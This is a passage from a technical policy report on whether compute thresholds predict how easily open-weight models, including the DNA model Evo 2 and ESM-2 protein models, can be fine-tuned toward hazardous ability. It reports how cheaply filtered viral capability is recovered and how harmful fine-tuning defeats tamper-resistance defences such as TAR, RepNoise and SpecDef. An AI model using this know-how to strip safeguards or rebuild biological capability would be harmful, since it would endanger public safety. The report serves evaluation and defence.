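Training data can also affect how much a model gains from reinforcement learning, even if nobody has removed a subject from it. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compared two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent.

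The researchers looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking results, going back after a mistake, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. They then trained Llama on examples of these habits before repeating the reinforcement learning, which narrowed the gap. Llama's parameter count did not change, so its size can't have been what limited it.

The likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs occasional examples to reward. If a model abandons a mistaken approach and starts again in one attempt out of a thousand, a group of 32 attempts at the same problem will contain no example of this about 97 per cent of the time. If the model does it in one attempt out of twenty, only about 19 per cent of groups will lack an example. A small amount of earlier training can therefore have a large effect on what later training achieves.

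The two models are closer in size than in training compute. Alibaba reports training the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, and Meta reports training the small Llama 3.2 models on up to 9 trillion, so training Qwen may have taken about twice as much compute. This could explain part of the original gap, but not Llama's improvement after extra training, which used very little compute compared with pre-training.

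The later experiments by Tan and colleagues and by Morris and colleagues, described above, found similar advantages for Qwen over Llama. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) extended the list of helpful habits to six, including summarising what the model has worked out so far.

A smaller model can outperform a larger one after both are trained in one of these habits. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) taught two Llama 3.2 models to backtrack while solving Countdown puzzles. In the strongest setting, the 1-billion-parameter model solved about 74 per cent of the puzzles and the 3-billion-parameter model solved between 62 and 64 per cent. These scores can't be compared with the 30 and 60 per cent above, because the training methods differ.

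None of these experiments involved a hazardous task, and a number puzzle is a narrow test. The results may be most relevant to cyber operations, where poor persistence and time management held gpt-oss back. If those weaknesses come from missing habits, suitable training might correct them in a model of the same size, though nobody has shown this for hazardous cyber skills.

### DNA and protein models against the 10²³ threshold

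Compute thresholds are harder to apply to biological sequence models because these models are usually much smaller than general language models. The now-revoked Executive Order 14110 set its 10²³ threshold specifically for them.

Evo 2 is a family of open-weight DNA models with 1, 7 and 40 billion parameters. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. According to *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), they did this so that the published model would not spread the ability to design viruses that cause human disease.

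*Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) reports 300 billion training tokens for the original Evo and 8.8 trillion for Evo 2, where each token is one letter of DNA. The compute estimates in the table use the formula 6ND and assume that each model went through its data once.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens in dataset | Estimated compute | Multiple of 10²³ |
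|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 | 7 billion | 300 billion | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 0.13 |
| Evo 2 | 1 billion | 8.8 trillion | 5.3 × 10²² FLOP | 0.5 |
| Evo 2 | 7 billion | 8.8 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.7 |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | 8.8 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 21 |

The estimates are rough because a dataset's size can differ from the number of tokens a model trained on. The 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 would fall below the threshold if it trained on fewer than about 2.4 trillion tokens. The largest model is well above the threshold, although its developers withheld the data that most concerned them. An unfiltered model trained on virus genomes could be more useful for causing harm with a small fraction of that compute.

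Size seems to have made little difference to Evo 2's ability with viruses. In *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests on virus genetics, the 1-, 7- and 40-billion-parameter models scored 26.9, 26.9 and 27.3 on how closely the short genes they generated matched real ones. If the score is the percentage of matching letters, random guessing would score about 25, since DNA has four letters.

### How far fine-tuning restored Evo 2

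Black and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 on genomes of viruses that infect humans. They measured perplexity, the number of equally likely choices that would match the model's uncertainty about the next token. Guessing DNA letters at random gives a perplexity of 4. On the viruses used for fine-tuning, the median fell from 3.84 to 2.16. On 12 viruses the model had not been trained on, it fell only from 3.83 to 3.55.

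As a control, the team fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect bacteria. This reduced perplexity on the same 12 viruses to 3.73, which was not statistically significantly different from 3.55. Much of the improvement on the training viruses may therefore have been memorisation.

The team also tested whether the model could predict which mutations would help an unfamiliar virus escape immunity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original model did no better than chance, the fine-tuned one scored 0.59, and an existing specialised tool scored 0.8. Fine-tuning thus recovered a little of the ability, but the specialised tool still predicted better. Black and colleagues note that they had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, so they may have underestimated what fine-tuning can achieve. They also did not test how well the model could generate new sequences.

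*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), which introduced BioRiskEval, tested how far fine-tuning carries over to related viruses. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on some species of a genus, using one H100 processor, the same Evo 2 model predicted the sequences of an excluded species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. Transfer to a different genus in the same family was much weaker. Perplexity fell by about 20 per cent in one case and did not fall significantly in the other.

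They also compared the model's predictions of how mutations affect human viruses with laboratory measurements. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relationship, rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after about 29 hours on an H100. That is close to the result for ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 29 hours is about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the 10²³ threshold.

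Some of the relevant information was present in Evo 2 before any fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues obtained a correlation of about 0.16 from the unmodified model by analysing its internal activity instead of its ordinary output. The model may have learned general patterns from other organisms that also apply to viruses. But Wei and colleagues describe the correlations as modest and say the model's current abilities are not readily exploitable for harm.

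Neither study could measure how much ability the filter removed, because no unfiltered version of Evo 2 exists. Comparing Evo 2 with ESM-2 can't isolate the filter's effect, since the two models differ in design and in the kind of sequence they were trained on.

### Matched protein models at five sizes

Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem by training their own pairs of models, with and without virus proteins in the training data. They used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained every model on about 315 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed virus proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8 per cent of the entries in the database. By the formula, training the largest model took 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a seventeenth of the 10²³ threshold.

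Filtering hardly changed the models' ability to predict the sequences of non-viral proteins. For viral proteins, the effect of filtering grew with model size. As model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation between the unfiltered model's predictions and the measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196. For a filtered model, the correlation rose by 0.071, about 36 per cent as much. For non-viral proteins, the correlation rose by almost exactly the same amount in both models.

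Greater size therefore did not make up for the missing data. This agrees with what Rathi and Radford found in language models, and Maiwald and colleagues cite another study that found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. But this result is an average, and there were large differences between viruses. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a single family accounted for about 78 per cent of the lost ability to predict sequences, while predictions of the effects of mutations hardly worsened for some other families.

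Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. The table gives the compute this took, in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP. The figures are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals.

| Parameters | To recover sequence prediction | To recover mutation prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | Below 0.04 | Below 0.15 |
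| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | Below 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The most expensive case cost $47 to $79 and took at most 0.4 per cent of the compute used to pre-train the model. Recovery slightly reduced performance on other proteins, but by far less than it improved performance on viruses.

These results bear directly on premises 2 and 3, which hold that more capable models need less data to learn a hazardous task. Maiwald and colleagues expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens, but concluded that they needed more overall. Larger models improved faster with each training step, but they also had more lost performance to recover.

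For sequence prediction, the evidence for that conclusion is clear only up to 650 million parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token, so its 14 to 24 units of compute cover as many tokens as 3.4 to 5.9 units would for the 650-million-parameter model. The smaller model took 4.1 to 4.6 units, which is within that range, so the larger model may have needed more tokens or fewer. The mutation prediction results suggest more strongly that the larger model needed more data.

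The target also differed by size, because each filtered model had to match its own unfiltered counterpart. This measures a filter's durability well, but not the fine-tuning cost defined earlier, which uses the same target score for every model. An attacker who needs a certain level of accuracy does not care how well an unfiltered model would have done. The filtered 3-billion-parameter model may well reach the unfiltered 650-million-parameter model's score with less data than the filtered 650-million-parameter model needs. Publishing the scores at each training step for all sizes on one scale would show whether it does.

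Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and data, so chance could account for some of the differences. They also used fewer training steps than the original ESM-2, and the effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped. Their tests measure skill with virus proteins, and there is no established way to convert such scores into a risk of harm. They suggest that recovery could become a substantial obstacle in much larger models, since its cost rises with scale. The cost would have to rise a great deal, because even a hundred times the highest recovery cost is less than $8,000.

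Restricting access to data may be a more promising way to prevent dangerous fine-tuning than restricting compute. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that if a model's weights and the data filtered out of its training are both public, filtering slows or deters misuse but does not block it. In the protein experiments, models learned to predict a virus family's sequences mainly by training on that family, and training on other families helped little. Withholding data on a dangerous family could therefore limit what fine-tuning achieves, but most of the relevant protein sequences are already public.

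## Training that makes a model harder to change

Two models of the same size, trained on the same text, can respond differently to fine-tuning if their developers trained them for different lengths of time or by different methods. Very long pre-training can unintentionally make a model fragile, and some safeguards are designed to make harmful fine-tuning slow or destructive. If either effect were strong enough, a model trained with more compute could be a worse starting point for an attacker than one trained with less, contrary to premise 4.

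### A longer-trained model that did worse

OLMo-1B is an open model with about 1 billion parameters, and its developers published checkpoints from many stages of its pre-training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned these checkpoints to follow requests, a process called instruction tuning. For each checkpoint, they searched for the best learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Before instruction tuning, checkpoints with more pre-training always scored higher. Afterwards, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 per cent lower on several standard tests than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion.

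Pre-training took about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP for the worse model and 1.4 × 10²² for the better one (using C ≈ 6ND), so the worse model used about 30 per cent more compute. Its performance had fallen to roughly that of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, which took half the compute. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining", though performance fell by only 2 or 3 per cent.

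The loss also depended on which skill was measured. When the checkpoints were taught to answer questions about images, their skill with images kept improving as pre-training went on, while some general skills declined. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo showed no overtraining in tests up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,500 when the small model began to decline, so the larger model may not have trained long enough to show the effect.

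### Why long training might make a model fragile

The OLMo checkpoints came from a single training run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the number of training tokens. To remove this complication, Springer and colleagues trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

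They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured the change in perplexity on ordinary web text. The same noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer. In an invented example, a model's perplexity falls from 20 to 18 to 17 as pre-training continues, while the noise adds 1, then 2, then 4. With noise, its perplexity goes from 21 to 20 and back to 21. More pre-training helps until the growing sensitivity to noise outweighs the improvement, and this happens sooner with stronger noise.

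Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and at a fixed learning rate it produced the same pattern. A lower learning rate limits the damage but can prevent the model from learning the new task well. Overtraining therefore does harm only if, as pre-training gets longer, the best learning rate for the task falls too slowly to offset the model's growing sensitivity to weight changes.

Springer and colleagues also proved that this happens in a much simpler network with two layers and no non-linear steps. Such a network learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. When it learns a feature of strength σ, its error on the pre-training task after noise changes by at least

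(2dγ² − σ)σ

where d is the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. Learning the feature removes σ² of error, but the noise now acts through that feature too and adds 2dγ²σ. If 2dγ² is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 removes 4 units of error and adds 1. A feature of strength 0.3 removes 0.09 and adds 0.15, so the noisy network would do better without it.

In this simple network, fine-tuning cannot create a feature that pre-training left at zero. The proof therefore covers how a model loses old skills, but not how it learns a missing one. An attacker would need to teach the model a missing skill if its developer had removed a dangerous subject.

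### Other explanations for overtraining

Later researchers agree that long pre-training can make a model fragile, but dispute whether the number of tokens is the cause. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) examined how far small disturbances during fine-tuning lead copies of one model to different solutions. It partly corroborates the finding of fragility, because longer pre-training sometimes made language models less stable.

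In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute catastrophic overtraining to the way developers reduce the learning rate towards the end of pre-training. A lower learning rate allows greater sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upwards as the weights change. In plain gradient descent, the simplest form of training, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Halving the learning rate doubles that limit, so a model can end pre-training with greater sharpness, and later fine-tuning then easily disrupts what it has learned.

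They estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights, much as Springer and colleagues had. The developers of two of the models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, had kept the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and lowered it only near the end. Sharpness stayed steady in both models until the learning rate fell, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, the amount the model forgot during fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

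Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is mostly correlational. Their explanation also doesn't fully account for the controlled experiments by Springer and colleagues, in which sensitivity grew with the number of tokens even though every model's learning rate fell to zero. But a longer run spends more steps at low learning rates, so both explanations could be partly right.

If the learning rate matters this much, two models with the same size, data and training compute could differ in how well they perform after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares nine versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differ only in learning rate and in weight decay, a setting that continually pulls the weights towards zero. At each learning rate, more weight decay improved results after fine-tuning on reasoning problems. The version that did best before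 fine-tuning was not always the best afterwards.

The damage also depends on the fine-tuning method. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested the same OLMo-1B checkpoints and found that a gradual transition from pre-training to instruction tuning reduced the damage. Some of the damage therefore comes from the abrupt change in training rather than from the checkpoint itself.

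### Learning a language the model has never seen

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested something closer to teaching a missing subject. The researchers trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. At intervals they copied each model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly its error fell. They then discarded the copy and continued training the original.

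In most sizes, training on the other languages at first helped the models learn Vietnamese, but eventually it began to hinder them. The turning point came later in larger models. The 5-million-parameter model got worse after its first cycle through the eight languages, and the 83-million-parameter model only after its seventh. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a law to these turning points, which in tokens is

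D = 6.5 × 10⁴ × N^0.827

where N is the parameter count without embeddings. It puts the turning point at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. This is consistent with the OLMo results, in which the small model declined after 2.5 trillion tokens and the larger one had not declined at 3 trillion.

The agreement could be partly luck, because the law extends far beyond the largest model they trained and two of the eight sizes lie well away from the fitted line. The loss of learning ability was also so small that differences between the languages could hide it, so the team had to restrict and smooth the measurements to find the turning points. The team also trained three models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these eventually declined too, so switching between languages was not the whole cause.

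These results seem to conflict with those of Rofin and colleagues, who describe overtrained models as quicker both to learn new features and to forget old ones. But the two teams measured different things. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned models to follow instructions, and those models already had most of the knowledge they needed, whereas Vietnamese was almost entirely new to the other team's models.

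### Overtraining and narrow skills

A model that forgets general skills during fine-tuning can still learn a narrow one, so an attacker who wants help with one dangerous task may not care if the model gets worse at common-sense puzzles. Losing general ability would matter more in a long cyber operation, where poor planning held back gpt-oss-120b in OpenAI's tests.

Some evidence comes from Springer and colleagues, who fine-tuned 30-million-parameter models on six harmless tasks, choosing the learning rate that worked best for each task. Very long pre-training eventually worsened performance on only two of the tasks, both of which involved sorting text into categories. In mathematics and code, the models got worse at predicting general text but not at the task they were learning.

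Much larger models can still make narrow gains after heavy pre-training. If the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on the full 18 trillion tokens, its ratio was about 2,600 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio at which OLMo-1B began to decline. Yet Morris and colleagues greatly improved its performance in mathematics by training 13 parameters. A version with less pre-training might have gained more, but none was available for comparison.

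None of these experiments involved a hazardous task. They give little reason to expect that overtraining would protect a model against someone who wants to teach it a single skill, especially one it already partly has.

### Safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning

Some developers try to build in tamper resistance, measured by how much further training a model's safeguards survive. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) reviews fifteen such defences, including two of the best known, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful text resembles random noise, which should leave harmful fine-tuning with little to build on.

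In TAR, the developer simulates many steps of harmful fine-tuning on the model, adjusts the original weights so that the safeguard would still have worked after those steps, and repeats the process. This takes a lot of compute because every adjustment needs a new simulated attack.

Both defences looked promising when their inventors tested them. In 2024, Qi and colleagues retested them under slightly different conditions and found, according to Zloczower and colleagues, that changes as minor as a new random seed could overturn the original conclusions. The defences failed even though no one had designed an attack specifically to beat them.

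Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measured how long the protection lasts. (Their lead author also led the work on RepNoise.) They retrained protected versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the biology the safeguards were meant to suppress, and counted the steps until accuracy on the WMDP biology questions passed 60 per cent. They tested five training speeds, and the table gives the average number of steps at the two fastest.

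| Model | Accuracy before retraining | Steps, second-fastest speed | Steps, fastest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 48% | 20 | 10 |
| ELM, a method of unlearning | 20% | 23 | 20 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29% | 66 | 66 |

TAR clearly delayed relearning, but only by a few dozen steps. At the slowest speed, by contrast, the unprotected model passed 60 per cent in 93 steps, while the TAR model was still at 31 per cent and the RepNoise model at 47 per cent when the test ended after 510 steps. A researcher who tested only at that speed would have concluded that both defences worked.

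The data-filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues lasted longer than any of these, taking 126 steps to reach 60 per cent at the fastest speed. However, that target was harder for it because its unfiltered counterpart was also weak in biology.

### Why the defences wear off

Zloczower and colleagues argue that every defence they reviewed assumes a limited attacker. Some protect the model against small changes to its weights, and others against a short simulated attack. Others, which they call self-destruction defences, are designed so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model's general ability. In every case, the attacker decides how long to train after the defender has settled on a design and released the model.

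To test the argument, they applied six of the defences to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and continued the same harmful fine-tuning for longer than usual, at three speeds. The six did not include TAR or RepNoise. A separate model scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request. All 72 runs on protected models ended with a higher score than at release, by 0.372 on average. On Llama 3.1 8B at the fastest speed, the six protected versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, close to the unprotected model's 0.528.

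One defence, VAA, did hold on Zephyr-7B. It kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout, but the protected model's average accuracy on general tests was only 43 per cent at release, compared with 66 for the unprotected version. On Qwen3-8B, VAA let harmfulness rise while general accuracy fell from 46 to 26 per cent at the fastest speed. An attacker would gain little from a model that inaccurate, so a rise in harmfulness doesn't always mean a defence has failed.

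The experiment included only one run for each combination of model, defence and speed. It mainly measured whether models would comply with harmful requests, so its results are more relevant to removing refusals than to teaching a new hazardous skill.

### A theoretical limit on slowing an attacker

Rosati and colleagues explain why it is difficult in principle to make fine-tuning slow. Where the loss curves sharply, large steps overshoot, so training must take smaller steps and more of them. In the most favourable case, for a method that follows only the slope of the loss, the number of steps needed is about

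√(2LR²/ε)

where L is the greatest curvature, R the distance between the starting weights and the target, and ε the error that the attacker will accept. Four times the curvature therefore means twice as many steps. The weights that solve a fine-tuning task usually lie close to the starting weights, so a defender can do little about R and has to increase L.

Their own defence, SpecDef, does this by increasing the strength of a few weight matrices by a large factor and compensating elsewhere, so the model's ordinary answers hardly change. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model, a strong enough version made harmful fine-tuning break down altogether. Each of the ten earlier defences in their main comparison let the model relearn harmful behaviour at one or more of the training speeds tested.

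But Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands such a defence can undo it. The extra computation this takes grows only with the logarithm of the factor the defender used, so it doubles if the defender squares that factor. They conclude that slowing down training can help against accidental misuse but offers limited security against a capable attacker. The proof applies to defences that control the speed of training, so it leaves open whether another kind could last.

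### Rehearsing longer attacks

PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), prepares a model for a longer attack. It simulates hundreds of steps of harmful fine-tuning, records the total change in the weights, and trains the model to stay safe when that change is added. It reuses the change for many updates, which avoids much of TAR's computation. The whole process takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as ordinary safety training.

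In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model protected with PATCHER complied with 18 per cent of the dangerous requests after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 56 per cent for a model with ordinary safety training and 91 per cent for one with TAR. These results come from the developers of a rival to TAR. PATCHER's advantage shrank when the harmful examples came from a different collection from those in the simulation. With one such collection, the PATCHER model complied with 71 per cent of the requests, compared with 76 per cent for the model with ordinary safety training.

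Longer simulations helped up to about 300 steps and then brought diminishing returns. The paper's mathematics suggests one reason. If the attacker trains for T steps and the defender simulates S of them, where S is at most T, the relative error in the defender's updates is at most about

η × (aT + b(T − S))

where η is the learning rate and a and b depend on the shape of the loss. Simulating the full attack makes S equal to T and removes the second part, but the first part still grows with T, which the attacker chooses. This is an upper limit on the error, so the actual error could be smaller. In the experiments, protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

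Developers could instead introduce desirable behaviour earlier in training. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed post-training data into the pre-training of models with 135 million parameters. The models kept more of what they had learned from that data when they were later fine-tuned on something else. This might help a model keep its refusals after a customer's harmless fine-tuning, but keeping them is harder when an attacker trains directly against them.

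### Could these effects reverse the ordering?

Overtraining can reverse the order of two versions of the same model, as it did with OLMo-1B, but those versions differed in compute by a factor of two at most. To see whether it could matter near a legal threshold, one can combine the law from Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues with C ≈ 6ND, which gives

C = 3.9 × 10⁵ × N^1.827

for the training compute at which a model starts to learn new material less easily. At the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, N is about 42 billion, and the model would have trained on about 40 trillion tokens. A smaller model with the same compute would be past its turning point, and a larger one would not have reached it. Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, would need more than 250 trillion.

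The law covers models over a hundred times smaller than this, so the figures are only a rough guide. They are even less certain for mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-235B-A22B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and its turning point would be about 23 trillion tokens if the law depends on active parameters, but over 160 trillion if it depends on total parameters.

The models most likely to become harder to fine-tune are small ones with very long training. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and its turning point would be about 10 trillion. For these models, training compute would slightly overstate how easily an outsider could teach them something new. That is a safer mistake for a regulator than missing a more dangerous model, which can happen with data filtering.

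Tamper-resistance training can slow fine-tuning more than ordinary unlearning does. At the fastest speed, the TAR model took about 3.3 times as many steps to relearn biology as the model with ordinary unlearning. In Canale's pilot study, a tenfold difference in model size also changed the number of examples needed by a factor of roughly 3.3, though for a different behaviour. TAR could therefore make a model as slow to retrain as one a tenth of its size without tamper resistance.

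Such a reversal would have little practical value, because it adds only 46 training steps to the attack. It also wouldn't change the fine-tuned ceiling if protected models eventually reach the same level as unprotected ones, as they nearly did on Llama 3.1 8B. A defence that held without damaging the model could make a large model less dangerous to release than a small one. To show that they had such a defence, developers would have to run the test that Zloczower and colleagues recommend, which continues the attack well past the length the defence was designed for and gives an unprotected copy the same training.

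## What predicts the result of fine-tuning better

Several measures predict fine-tuning results better than model size or training compute, particularly among models of similar scale. However, most of them require access to a trained model, and researchers have tried them mainly on harmless tasks. A size or compute threshold is in effect a forecast that fine-tuning could make the models above it hazardous but not the models below it. Regulators could measure the accuracy of that forecast by comparing it with the results of fine-tuning tests.

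### Scoring a threshold

Suppose that developers release 200 open-weight models in a year, and that an attacker could make 20 of them hazardous within a set fine-tuning budget. A compute threshold flags 30 models, including 12 of the 20. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Can become hazardous | Cannot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Below the threshold | 8 | 162 | 170 |
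| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Recall is the share of hazardous models that the threshold catches, here 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged models that are hazardous, here 12 out of 30, or 40 per cent. Picking 30 models at random would catch three hazardous ones on average, so the threshold catches four times as many as chance would. The overall share of models classified correctly is a poor guide because hazardous models are rare. The threshold classifies 174 of the 200 models correctly, but a rule that flagged nothing would classify 180 correctly.

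Now suppose that better fine-tuning methods let attackers make 20 more of the small models hazardous. The same threshold now flags only 12 of the 40 hazardous models, so recall falls to 30 per cent. Precision stays at 40 per cent, so a regulator who examines only flagged models wouldn't notice the change. Testing some models below the threshold would reveal it. In a random sample of 20 such models, the expected number of hazardous ones rises from about one to about three.

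Lowering the threshold would improve recall but usually reduce precision. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this trade-off for three possible thresholds. It calls 10²⁴ FLOP the most cautious but possibly a needless burden. It says that models at 10²⁵ may already have dangerous capabilities, and that those at 10²⁶ would have new capabilities that are hard to predict.

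*Small models, big threats* (2026) found a similar problem with limits on access to compute. It compared the compute needed for harmful campaigns using small models with the compute used in ordinary business and academic work. A single academic experiment used enough compute to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore disrupt a lot of legitimate work.

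How much precision to give up depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If a full test costs $100,000 and catching a hazardous model before release prevents $10 million of harm, it is worth testing any group in which more than 1 per cent of models are hazardous. In the original example, almost 5 per cent of the models below the threshold are hazardous, so it would be worth testing them all.

### What each predictor requires

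The table lists the main alternatives to size and compute, with the earliest point at which someone could use each.

| Predictor | What it requires | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|
| Size or training compute | Planned parameter and token counts | Before training |
| Knowledge of the training data | Records of what the developer included and removed | Before training |
| Pre-training loss | The model's error on a shared body of text | During training |
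| Benchmark scores | A checkpoint to test | During training |
| Capability factors | Scores for many models on many benchmarks | During training |
| Small fine-tuning runs | Weights and examples of the task | During training |
| Full fine-tuning test | Final weights, task data, a skilled team and a computing budget | Before release |

Training compute can be estimated before a model is trained, which helps a government that wants advance notice of a large training run. This matters less for open weights, because release is the step that can't be reversed, and by then the developer has a finished model and could use any of these methods.

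### Pre-training loss

Within one model family, pre-training loss predicts the result of fine-tuning well, because it measures what training achieved rather than the compute it used. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned unfinished versions of OpenLLaMA, an open model series, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Models with the same pre-training loss scored about the same on general knowledge and grade-school mathematics after fine-tuning, whatever their size.

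Loss can predict fine-tuning results very poorly among models of equal size that were trained differently. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each, varying the training objective, the mix of sources and the filtering. They then fine-tuned all 50 on three kinds of task and tried to predict which model in each of the 1,225 possible pairs would do better.

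The table shows how often three methods picked the right model, averaged over 20 random selections of test models. Perplexity is a measure of pre-training loss. The few-shot score comes from giving a model five worked examples in its prompt, followed by a question and documents that help answer it. The combined method is a classifier trained on five measures, including the other two.

| Predictor | Common-sense reasoning | Questions with documents | Questions from memory |
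|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 31% | 37% | 33% |
| Few-shot score | 69% | 72% | 68% |
| Combined | 75% | 73% | 75% |

Perplexity predicted the results of fine-tuning worse than a coin toss would. One possible reason is that some versions of the model learned to fill gaps in a text instead of always predicting the next token. This can help with later fine-tuning but make next-token prediction worse. A compute threshold would do no better than a coin toss, because all the models had the same size and amount of training.

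Even the combined method was wrong about a quarter of the time. It was right about 90 per cent of the time for the fifth of model pairs that differed most after fine-tuning, but close to chance for the fifth that differed least. It worked better for making a shortlist, since the best model was always among the seven or eight it ranked highest. A regulator could use such a method to decide which models to test further, but not to clear a model for release.

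### Benchmark scores before fine-tuning

Some benchmarks predict fine-tuning results much better than others. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* that pre-trained models' scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests such as MMLU correlated only weakly with how well the same models answered open-ended medical questions after post-training. Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge may therefore not predict how useful a fine-tuned model's full answers would be.

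Their alternative tests whether a model can recognise a good answer before it can write one. They prepared pairs of answers that differed in whether they met criteria such as factual accuracy or completeness, and counted how often a pre-trained model assigned a higher probability to the better answer. Across models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, this frequency correlated at over 0.9 with the scores of the developers' own post-trained versions. Part of this correlation probably reflects general capability, since the larger models in a family usually did better on both measures.

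Li and colleagues also trained three models themselves by reinforcement learning on medical questions. Their test had correctly predicted the ranking, with Qwen2.5-14B first, Qwen3-4B second and the larger Qwen2.5-7B third. This result is stronger evidence against parameter count as a predictor than against compute, because Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B may have taken roughly equal compute. That would be so if Alibaba trained Qwen3-4B on the same 36 trillion tokens as its largest Qwen3 model, and Qwen2.5-7B on the full 18 trillion reported for its series.

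A model's score after one stage of fine-tuning can also be a poor predictor of its score after the next. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), which used over a million GPU-hours on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, found many cases where a high mathematics score after supervised fine-tuning did not lead to a high score after reinforcement learning. Two better predictors were loss on unseen reasoning examples and the share of problems a model solved at least once in many attempts.

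The second measure makes sense because reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to reward, and a test with only one attempt can miss them. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will almost certainly fail a single attempt, but it has a 47 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. Allowing many attempts takes more compute, particularly if the answers are long.

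### Capability factors

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 pre-trained models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. Three underlying factors accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the first alone, a kind of general capability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent.

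Within a family, this first factor rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, but the rate and the starting level differed between families.

Ruan and colleagues tested the factors by fitting their formulas to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, then predicting how 30 models trained with more compute would do on tasks where success had seemed to appear suddenly. The predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute or size. They also published predictions for future models in May 2024, and these held up well for models released by that September, including Llama 3.1 405B.

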